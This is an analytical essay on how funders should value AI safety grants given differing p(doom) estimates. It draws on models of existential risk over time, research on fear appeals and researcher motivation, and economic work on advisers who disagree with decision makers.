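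A large discount is more likely to come from other dangers within AI. Two people might both put p(doom) at 90% for this century. The first expects only one kind of catastrophe, a takeover by misaligned systems. The second gives such a takeover a 50% chance and puts the independent risk from other AI dangers, such as AI-designed weapons or a permanent dictatorship, at 80%. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point adds one point to the chance of survival for the first person and 0.2 points for the second. A funder who knows only that both people said 90% can't tell these cases apart.

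The same thing can happen within a single technical problem. Growiec and Prettner divide the danger after an AI takeover into two parts. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, or it may start with good ones but later refuse correction when circumstances change. In one of their illustrative scenarios, transformative AI has a 90% chance of arriving, a 95% chance of then taking over, and a 90% chance of each of the two failures, which makes p(doom) 85%. Solving either problem alone lowers it to 77%, and solving both lowers it to zero, so the first solution reduces p(doom) by about eight points and the second by 77. Someone who thinks AI safety requires solving many separate problems has good reason to doubt the value of a grant for one of them, but should value a programme that could solve them all much more than the combined value of solving each one alone.

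However, a very high p(doom) from AI is background risk for work on everything else. In the logistic model, the marginal effect is α × a × s for work on AI and α × b × s for work on another danger, where a and b are the two risks and s is the overall chance of survival. Suppose the other danger is an extinction-level pandemic with a 10% risk, and α is the same for both. The table gives the marginal effects divided by α.

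| AI risk this century | Overall chance of survival | Work on AI | Work on extinction-level pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |

When the AI risk rises from 20% to 99%, work on AI loses about 94% of its value and work on extinction-level pandemics loses almost 99%. Believing that AI catastrophe is nearly certain is therefore not a good reason to move from AI safety to another extinction risk, unless α is much higher there. Forethought reaches the equivalent result for survival and flourishing: if a unit of work moves the log-odds of each equally, it achieves more on whichever is less likely to go well.

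### Help that arrives sooner

Background risk lowers the value of every project that pays off only if humanity survives, such as work on flourishing. A funder who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 95% should value a one-percentage-point gain in flourishing at a twentieth of what it would be worth if survival were certain, and lower still after accounting for other dangers. Treating malaria this year is different, because the patient benefits even if a catastrophe follows a decade later.

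In the earlier comparison, the $1 million safety grant was 40 times as good as a health charity if it raised the overall chance of survival by one in a million. If it lowers only the AI risk by one in a million, and other dangers total 80%, it is eight times as good under the product formula. So a large background risk can change the choice between a safety grant and a health charity, even when it doesn't change how two AI safety grants rank.

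For people alive today, though, the product formula overstates the discount, because it measures only whether humanity survives to the end of the century. Suppose an AI catastrophe would come within a few years, while the other dangers build up steadily to 80% over 80 years, or about 2% a year. Someone the grant saves from the AI catastrophe, who would have 40 years left if there were no other dangers, can expect to live about 27 of them. The grant then keeps more than two-thirds of its value and is about 27 times as good as the health charity. The full 80% discount applies to the value of future generations, who benefit only if humanity escapes every danger. The size of that value depends partly on whether the dangers recur in later centuries.

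### Choosing projects that need the rest to go well

Forethought's advice to act as if the other factors will go well also applies when those factors are dangers. Suppose the great powers are equally likely to be at peace or at war, and the total risk from other dangers is 10% in peacetime and 80% in a war. One project would set up international inspections of AI developers, cutting AI risk by one percentage point in peacetime but not at all in a war. Another would prepare wartime safety measures, cutting AI risk by three points in a war but not at all in peacetime.

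On average, the wartime project cuts AI risk by 1.5 points and the inspections cut it by 0.5. But the inspections raise the overall chance of survival more, by 0.45 points compared with 0.30, because a world at peace is much more likely to escape the other dangers. The wartime project would have to cut AI risk by 4.5 points in a war to match the inspections. This comparison treats the chance of war as fixed. A funder who could make peace more likely shouldn't do that, since preventing the war would lower the other dangers from 80% to 10%.

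## What if the risk stays high for centuries?

Surviving AI this century would not protect humanity from later dangers. If every century is as dangerous as this one, the future is probably short, so surviving the present danger preserves little. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this point against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far above that of fighting poverty or disease. People who hold that view often think the risk is high, and he argues that a high risk usually makes reducing it less valuable. He represents pessimism with a total risk of 20% per century, from AI and all other causes. That is moderate by the standards of AI safety, but his formulas also apply at 90%.

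### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving this one and the next, and so on. Adding up the centuries gives:

value of the future = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

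At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one. At 20% it is worth four, and at 90% only a ninth of a century.

Now suppose a grant removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which comes to v ÷ r. The grant is therefore worth:

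f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% or 2% is worth half of v, the value of one century. A higher risk gives the grant more danger to remove, but shortens the future the grant saves by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, which is far from astronomical. Thorstad notes that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of v, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

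If the grant instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, its value is f × v ÷ r, which falls as the risk rises. Taking one point off the risk is worth half a century at a 2% risk, a twentieth of a century at 20% and about a ninetieth at 90%. Work is also worth more at low risks in the logistic model. A unit of work raises the chance of surviving this century by α × r(1 − r), so it is worth α × (1 − r) × v. That increase is the same at a 10% risk as at a 90% risk, but if the risk recurs in every century, the work is worth nine times as much at 10%.

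However, v ÷ r can never be less than v. Permanent danger can take away the value of later centuries, but surviving this one is still worth a whole century of human life. The earlier $1 million grant beat a health charity even when only people alive now were counted, so the case for it doesn't depend on a long future. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive now alone. His argument matters most to funders who give for the sake of future generations.

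### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries could hold more people with better lives, so Thorstad tries several rates of growth in the value of a century. The tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one if growth is linear, 100 times if it is quadratic, and 1,000 times if it is cubic. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one. The 90% row applies his formulas to a very high risk estimate.

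| Risk in every century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Growth makes every grant more valuable, but the increase is far larger under an optimist's risk estimate than under a pessimist's. At a permanent 90% risk, growth hardly changes a grant's value because humanity almost never survives to reach the better centuries.

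Cubic growth would occur if settlers spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed. Thorstad doubts this will happen soon enough to matter, and points out that the best population models forecast decline. He dismisses endless exponential growth. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

Suppose instead that one action could lower the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The larger gain is substantial, but few grants could plausibly achieve it.

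### A limited period of danger

Many pessimists expect the danger to pass. According to the time of perils hypothesis, new technology has made existential risk unusually high, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives long enough to manage it. Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to defend the view that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

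Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and V_SAFE the value of the safe future that follows them. A grant that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries. It is always less than one century, so any astronomical value has to come from the part after the plus sign. In that part, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and V_SAFE is what humanity gets if it survives them all.

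The next table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk, again measured in centuries like this one. He does not tabulate the case of a single dangerous century, so that column is calculated from his formula.

| Risk per century once the danger is over | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
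| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Funding safety work has a high expected value only if the dangerous period is short and the future after it is very safe. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, how safe the world becomes afterwards makes little difference, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long.

Thorstad illustrates this with a dangerous weekend. Suppose you have a 20% chance of dying each day, but will probably have a long and happy life if you survive. You should put a great deal of effort into surviving. If you face the same daily risk for a whole year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so he thinks you should focus on making your remaining time as happy as possible.

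The example assumes that you can change the odds for only a day or so. A treatment that cut the daily risk to 0.1% for the whole year would give you a 69% chance of surviving the year, and would be worth almost any price. A long period of danger is therefore a reason to prefer grants with lasting effects, such as grants to found an institution that will still be working centuries later.

### When a higher risk makes the grant more valuable

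A higher risk has two opposite effects on the main term, r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE. It gives the grant more to remove this century, which raises r, and it makes the later dangerous centuries harder to survive, which lowers (1 − r)^(N−1). The slope of the product is zero when 1 − r = (N − 1) × r, so the term is largest at:

r = 1 ÷ N

A grant that removes a tenth of this century's risk helps most when the risk per century is 10% if there are ten dangerous centuries, or 50% if there are two. With only one, there are no later dangerous centuries to survive, so the benefit keeps growing as the risk rises towards 100%. The table shows how many percentage points such a grant adds to the chance of reaching safety.

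| Risk per dangerous century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

So pessimism does not always lower the value of reducing risk, even in Thorstad's model. With two dangerous centuries, the grant's main term is eight times as large at a 20% risk as at a 2% risk. With five, the term peaks at a 20% risk.

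These figures assume that the grant removes the same fraction of any risk, which is hard to believe when the risk is 99%. If the grant instead shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, it is worth most when the risk per century is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the number of dangerous centuries. That is 50% for one dangerous century, as in the earlier logistic calculation, and 9% for ten.

A funder therefore needs to know why an applicant's estimate is high. One applicant might put the risk this century at 95% because superintelligence is extremely hard to control, but expect a controlled one to keep humanity safe afterwards. Another might say 95% because companies and governments are reckless with every powerful technology, so the next one should be just as dangerous. If "safe" means a risk of 0.1% per century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries on the first view,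 and 1.05 on the second, where the risk stays at 95%. The same increase in the chance of surviving this century is therefore about 950 times as valuable on the first view.

In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the argument that AI may end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He sets the argument aside, saying it raises questions too difficult to address in one paper. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on existential risk in general, but the value of AI safety work depends heavily on whether the argument is right.

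The answer may also differ between kinds of AI safety work. A treaty that stops anyone building superintelligence doesn't end the danger, because a later government could abandon it. Suppose the treaty has a 20% chance of collapsing in each century, a collapse is always fatal, and there are no other dangers. The treaty then has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, and surviving this century is worth five centuries. If people use the treaty's first century to learn how to build superintelligence safely, surviving that century could be worth 1,000 centuries.

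### Could wisdom or wealth end the danger?

Thorstad looks for something other than AI that could make the future safe. Risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% per century to 0.1%, or 2,000-fold to reach 0.01%. He finds no convincing reason to expect either reduction.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk, so he tests two of the virtues Ord lists, unity and patience. A country that cares only about its own citizens undervalues protecting everybody else, and a united humanity would correct this. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important, and the limit is lower for China and India, which each have more than 15%. To make governments more patient, countries can appoint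 commissioners or assemblies to speak for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity includes only how much more a united world would care about the risk. Unity would also remove some of the causes, including wars between great powers and races to deploy dangerous technology first, so the effect could be more than twentyfold. Thorstad is still right that nobody has shown it would be 200-fold, or that unity is coming.

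Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from economic growth is more precise, and Thorstad ranks it among the best. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. The risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Some economists expect pollution to follow the same curve, with countries polluting more as they industrialise and cleaning up once they can afford to.

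Thorstad has three doubts about this:

- Consumption drives climate change, but technology drives the risks that worry pessimists most. Results about consumption may not carry over, because technology serves the safety sector as well.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but someone could also use it to steer one towards us.
- The model describes what a society would do if it spent its money in the best way. Real countries leave global safety to one another, and politicians think about the next election.

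Thorstad also doubts that spreading to other planets would lower the risk much. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all risks this century. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence that could take over the Earth would fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

### Danger measured in years

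A model that divides time into centuries is too coarse for AI, which could become dangerous and then safe within a few decades. Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), extends the model to use single years and allows an action's effects to last any length of time. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and then about 1% per century. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

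Muñoz Morán combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. The table gives some of his results for a much smaller action, which reduces the risk by a relative 0.01% for five years. Under rapid growth, the value of each year rises steeply and then levels off at a very high cap, as it might if advanced AI transformed the economy.

| Pattern of risk | Every year has today's value | Rapid growth up to a cap |
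|---|---|---|
| The same risk for ever | 4.4 hours of today's world | 180 years |
| Slowly falling risk | 4.6 hours | 203 years |
| One dangerous period, then safety | 3.2 days | 8,620 years |
| Two dangerous periods, with safety between and after them | 2.7 days | 6,990 years |

If value stays constant, the action is worth about 18 times as much when the danger ends as when it is permanent. A second dangerous period reduces this value by only about 18%, so the argument works even if the time of perils isn't the last one. Growth matters much more than whether the danger ends or returns. In the rapid growth column, the action is worth 180 years of today's world even under permanent danger. This is a huge gain from so small an action, so a future needn't be long to be valuable.

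Even 4.4 hours adds up to about four million years of life across 8 billion people. If the health charity saves 200 lives per $1 million and each person saved lives another 60 years, a funder could pay about $330 million for the action before the charity became the better choice.

The value of a cut in risk depends heavily on how long it lasts. With constant value and a single dangerous period, the same cut is worth 3.2 days if it lasts five years, 32 days if it lasts 50, and 76 days if it lasts 500. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions will last more than 50 years, since the next government might, for example, repeal a law restricting computing power for AI. He also asks how to count an action that someone else would have taken a few years later. A funder who pays for a ten-year safeguard five years before another donor would have has arguably bought only five years of protection.

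How long a safety measure lasts matters even when the danger is brief. Suppose AI poses a 90% risk, spread evenly over ten years, after which the world is safe. Cutting one year's risk by a tenth adds 0.26 percentage points to the chance of survival. Cutting the risk by a tenth in all ten years adds 2.9 points, about 11 times as much. A grant for a rule that expires after a year would therefore have to cost far less to compete with a grant for a rule that lasts.

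Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, *How bad would human extinction be?*, concludes that vast value appears only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions. This supports Thorstad on the main point, but the critics answer that a funder only has to give those scenarios some probability.

### Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

If a funder expects a 90% risk in this century and in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 1.1 centuries. If the funder also allows a 1% chance that the risk will fall permanently to 0.01% per century once humanity survives this one, surviving is worth about 101 centuries, and almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance.

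In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) thinks the chance of lasting safety is higher than this. He starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. Humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years at that rate. Rendall objects that AI risk is different, because superintelligence may be dangerous only while it is arriving, whereas nuclear weapons threaten us for as long as they exist. Superintelligence may also prove impossible to build. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he answered that the estimate was just his subjective judgement, though he felt confident that 0.5% was too low.

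He also argues that uncertainty about the annual risk makes the future longer on average. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but a fixed rate halfway between them would give only a 0.4% chance. This uncertainty raises the value of a grant that reduces the risk by the same number of percentage points whichever rate is right. It doesn't change the value of a grant that removes a fixed fraction of the risk, which is worth f × v in the Simple Model under any rate. Such a grant removes the most risk in worlds where the risk is high, and those worlds have short futures.

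*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a pseudonymous blog post, revived the argument in late 2025. It supposes only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that no other danger would kill everyone before humanity reached it. Together these assumptions make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, but that reduction hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people. The post adds that a civilisation lasting only 10,000 years might still create enormous value, which agrees with the figures for rapid growth above.

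With numbers that large, even a one in 10^20 reduction in risk has a higher expected value than any health charity, so the reasoning returns to the problem of the stranger in the alley. A grant with a one-in-a-million effect doesn't need such large numbers. One reader also observed that the case for safety work used to require only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology that can remove every other danger. The reader thought such extra assumptions would make the case much less attractive to many people, including funders.

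The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues more generally, without such extreme figures, that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average. Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, calling this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that Chappell gives no evidence for the 1%. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols for ever, but nobody would give that one a 1% chance.

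Thorstad then says the time of perils requires the risk to be very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century. The risk must fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, then stay that low for a million or a billion years without exception. He says it isn't obvious whether all of this together deserves a probability near 1%, 10^−5 or 10^−15. He adds that defenders of longtermism, the view that the far future should largely determine what we do now, answer several different objections in the same way, and that each time the value of their preferred projects shrinks by another few factors of ten.

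In the example, the funder's decision depends on which of these probabilities is right. A one-in-100,000 chance of lasting safety makes surviving this century worth 1.2 centuries instead of 101. But if the risk could fall to one in 100 million per century, the same chance would be worth 1,000 centuries. The average stays low only if the probability of lasting safety shrinks as fast as the possible future gets longer, and Bentham's Bulldog reasonably doubts that it does.

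In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He doesn't think Thorstad can treat his own starting assumptions as correct by default. He also considers it a failure of imagination to dismiss the idea that superintelligence could make the world much safer.

Chappell has the stronger argument about AI, because people have given specific reasons for expecting lasting safety. EA Forum's *Time of perils* collects Carl Shulman's reasons. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat engineered diseases, aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and stable AI systems to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. These predictions may be wrong, but they aren't arbitrary in the way the carols are. They also fit well with extreme pessimism about AI, because someone who thinks a misaligned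 superintelligence could overpower every government on Earth can hardly be sure that an aligned one would be too weak to stop a pandemic.

The ability to stop a pandemic doesn't guarantee the ability to keep the world safe for a million years. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) lists 18 premises that may be necessary for aligned AI to end the danger and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. They concern present risk, what aligned AI could do, the quality of the future, and ethics. He thinks it is reasonable to assign a low probability to all of them being true, possibly below 1%. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be 1.8%.

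But they aren't independent, and Bernard says that some may not be necessary. Six of them only establish that the risk is high now, which a pessimist about AI already believes. If the other 12 each have an 80% chance of holding, the probability that they all hold is about 7%. The funder who otherwise expects a 90% risk in every century would then value surviving this one at roughly 690 centuries.

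## Does an applicant's belief about the risk change what a grant achieves?

A funder values a grant using its own probabilities. Suppose two applicants propose the same work and would do it equally well, but one puts p(doom) for this century at 20% and the other at 95%. If the funder thinks the work would raise the chance of survival by one in a million, that holds whichever applicant does it. If a funder whose own p(doom) is 30% used the second applicant's estimate instead, it would conclude that the work achieves little because catastrophe is nearly certain. It would undervalue the grant more than fourfold, since s(1 − s) is 0.21 at the funder's estimate and 0.0475 at the applicant's.

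An applicant's estimate of the risk affects what their grant achieves only if it changes their work, such as how hard they try or what they choose to work on. An applicant who knows something the funder doesn't could also give the funder a reason to revise the funder's own estimate, but that would change the value of other people's grants too.

### Do people who expect the worst try less hard?

Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, provides a natural experiment because each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that, among people who started with the same risk, those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life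 expectancy was about 1, which means that if people expect to live 10% fewer years, about 10% fewer of them go to college.

The comparison is fair because chance decides who inherits the mutation. But a degree takes decades to pay for itself and does nothing to stop the disease, so a patient can skip college without being discouraged. Safety researchers, by contrast, work on the risk they fear. The closest parallel is a researcher who expects catastrophe within five years and therefore won't start a doctorate or a ten-year research programme, but who may still work extremely hard on short projects.

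Psychologists have studied fear more directly, through public health messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that behaviour changed most when a message both frightened people and convinced them they could do something about the danger. Frightening messages that left people feeling they could do little produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject.

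Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, later combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put the average recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of those that asked for repeated effort, which is what research requires. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

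Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Another review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, is more critical of fear appeals and concludes that the experiments are evidence against threatening people about their health. It too finds that people need to believe protective action works and that they can carry it out. The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come largely from different studies, which also differed in other ways, so the assurance may not explain the whole gap.

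None of this evidence tests the belief that worries a funder. A typical health message warns that something terrible will happen unless people act, whereas someone with a p(doom) of 95% thinks catastrophe will probably happen even if they do. Messages that don't assure people that action would help often leave the question open, so their lack of backfire is weak evidence about people who are convinced that it wouldn't.

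A large experiment on climate change provides more relevant evidence. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. It raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other exercise. Participants could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. People who read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages than the control group.

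Fear may have led people to talk instead of work, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the scale of the problem may have made planting a tree seem futile. But people may simply have run out of patience, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. They included writing a letter to a future child and reading an appeal to work together, neither of which is obviously a message of despair. Half of all participants also completed the full eight pages, which left little room for any exercise to do better than the control. In a linked study, neither academics nor the public predicted the effects on behaviour better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. A funder is unlikely to be much better at predicting how gloom affects an applicant.

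### What is known about AI safety researchers

There is very little direct evidence. No published study appears to compare how much safety researchers with different p(doom) estimates achieve, or to follow the same researchers as their estimates change.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that about 125 alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment. So plenty of people evidently keep working in a field they expect to fall short. But the survey leaves out people who had already given up, and doubting that the field is on track is a much milder view than expecting catastrophe with 95% probability.

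The remaining evidence is anecdotal. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, reports its author's impression that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope and seldom from overwork. It advises people who conclude that their work is too unlikely to help to stop doing it. It also warns that hopelessness can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause, and suggests asking whether the person also feels hopeless about things unrelated to AI. If depression can cause hopelessness, it could make people both more pessimistic and less productive, so a survey that found pessimists to be less productive wouldn't show that pessimism was to blame. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes several patterns of distress besides "doomerism". Therapists mostly see people who are struggling,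 so this doesn't show how common such problems are among applicants.

Patients and the general public are a poor guide to these researchers because the groups were selected differently. Nobody chooses to inherit Huntington's disease, and the climate volunteers had only signed up for a survey, whereas safety researchers chose their work, often because of their estimates. Suppose 1,000 people become convinced that p(doom) is 95%, and 900 of them get discouraged and choose other careers. A study of all 1,000 would find that pessimism discourages most people, but a funder would mostly hear from the 100 who kept going. Some of them may enjoy the problems for their own sake, and others may share Yudkowsky's view that improving the odds is worth doing even if everyone will probably die.

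This filter isn't perfect, because people also stay in a field for the salary or for their friends, and somebody can lose hope halfway through a grant. But if pessimism made an applicant work a fifth less, the grant would lose about a fifth of its value, which is small compared with the difference a change of project can make.

### Why pessimists choose different projects

One hypothetical project, the incremental one, is certain to multiply the odds of survival by 1.5. Another, the long shot, has a 5% chance of multiplying them by 400 and otherwise achieves nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each would add, on average, to the chance of surviving AI this century.

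| p(doom) before | Gain from the incremental project | Gain from the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.0 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the incremental project is four times as good as the long shot. If the risk is 99%, the long shot is eight times as good, because the incremental project barely changes the chance of survival, while a breakthrough from the long shot would raise it to 80%. Two people who agree on how each project would change the odds of survival should still choose differently if they disagree about the baseline risk.

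A grant's value to the funder depends on the funder's own estimate of the risk. A funder at 50% who lets an applicant at 99% pick the project gets the long shot, which gains 2.5 points, instead of the incremental project, which gains 10. A funder at 99% who backs a moderate gains half a point instead of 4, which is a smaller loss in points but a larger share of what was available. A funder who considers both estimates equally likely to be right should still lean towards the incremental project, which gains 5.2 points on average against 3.2. Real projects rarely differ this much, and the long shot's 5% chance of success is the number most likely to be wishful, because the applicant who estimates it also needs the long shot to work.

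Pessimism also makes criticism of existing plans more attractive. Suppose an AI company plans to rely on a particular safety technique. A researcher who thinks it has a 95% chance of failing expects a thorough test to expose the flaw. One who puts the chance at 10% thinks the test would probably find nothing, and would rather spend the time making the technique cheaper or more reliable. The optimist's work is worth more if the technique is basically sound, but if nobody with doubts applies for a grant, the test may never happen.

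A pessimist about every technical approach may give up on making AI safe and try to stop people building it, as MIRI did. Someone with a moderate estimate has more reason to improve the methods that companies already use, write standards they could adopt, or strengthen their security. But the estimate alone doesn't determine the choice. A researcher may put p(doom) at 95% because everyone else is neglecting an approach that the researcher believes in. Most of the researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues thought that current work covers the plausible approaches poorly. Someone who agrees with them and has a new idea could be gloomy about the field but confident about the project, and research on fear suggests that effort depends on confidence that action will work.

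### What a funder gains from disagreement

Economists have found a reason for funders not to back only people who share their own estimate of the risk, even if pessimists and moderates choose different projects. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study a decision maker who relies on an adviser for evidence. The two want the same thing and differ only in what they expect the truth to be, and they know that they disagree. The decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little, even though that adviser has no special talent.

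In the model, a funder has to decide how much to spend on preventing superintelligence, and the right amount depends on how dangerous it would be. The danger and the spending are numbers on the same scale, and the loss is the square of the difference between them. The applicant works to obtain a result that bears on the danger, and more work makes getting one more likely. The applicant can hide the result but can't falsify it, and the funder then decides how much to spend.

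Let m be the gap between the two people's initial opinions, and w the weight that both would put on a result, from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence. Before any result, the applicant thinks the funder's decision is wrong by m. Afterwards the gap shrinks to (1 − w) × m, because both have moved towards the evidence. If the funder sees every result, the applicant's gain from obtaining one is:

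w × (initial variance) + m² − (1 − w)² × m²

The first part of the gain comes from knowing more, and a like-minded applicant gets it too. The rest comes from persuasion. The applicant expects the evidence to prove them right, so they expect a result to move the funder closer to what they regard as the correct decision. If the initial variance is 1 and w is a half, a like-minded applicant gains 0.5 from a result. An applicant whose opinion differs from the funder's by one standard deviation gains 1.25, two and a half times as much, and so has a much stronger reason to seek a result.

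The drawback is that the applicant may not report everything. Suppose the funder expects a danger of 0 on some scale, the more pessimistic applicant expects 1, and the applicant has an even chance of obtaining a result. The applicant will then hide any result between about −2.3 and −0.3. These results are mildly reassuring, and reporting them would lead the funder to spend less than the applicant thinks right. A result below −2.3 is so reassuring that even the applicant wants the funder to know.

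A funder who understands this will treat silence as mildly reassuring and set spending at about −0.15 instead of 0. Che and Kartik call this response "prejudice". It gives the applicant another reason to find something worth showing, which raises their gain from a result to about 1.6. The funder should expect the applicant to hide 37% of all results, which loses about a fifth of the research's value. A like-minded applicant who reports everything would be just as useful with only a 39% chance of obtaining a result, instead of 50%. An optimistic applicant would behave the same way, but would hide mildly alarming results.

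If every applicant worked equally hard, the best choice would be one who shares the funder's beliefs. Disagreement helps only by making the applicant work harder. Che and Kartik prove that a small disagreement is beneficial overall, because the wish to persuade the funder already increases effort while the harm from hiding evidence is still almost zero. The proof doesn't establish that a funder with a p(doom) of 25% should look for somebody at 99%.

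It also matters whether the applicant and funder disagree about the facts or want different things. An applicant who would oppose building superintelligence even if it proved safe doesn't expect evidence to win the funder over, so they lose the motive to persuade but are still tempted to hide results. A pessimist who would love to see AI succeed is a better prospect. In the example, if that enthusiasm exactly offsets the disagreement left after a result, the applicant has no reason to hide the result and still gains 0.75 from it, 50% more than a like-minded person would.

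### Advice or delegation?

The benefit depends on who makes the final decision. When Che and Kartik let the adviser decide, the adviser has no one left to persuade and becomes complacent. In the example, the gain from a result falls from 1.25 to 0.5, even if everyone can see the results, and the best person to delegate the decision to is someone who agrees with the funder.

When a funder pays for a test of a safety technique to decide whether to support it on a larger scale, the grant is close to buying advice. A sceptic then has good reason to look for flaws, and an enthusiast to look for proof. An unrestricted five-year grant to run a campaign or a laboratory is close to delegation, and a funder who disagrees with the recipient gets the recipient's judgement without the extra effort to find evidence. Many research grants fall in between, since even a researcher with complete freedom may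 want to convince AI companies or other researchers, or need to convince the funder again when the money runs out.

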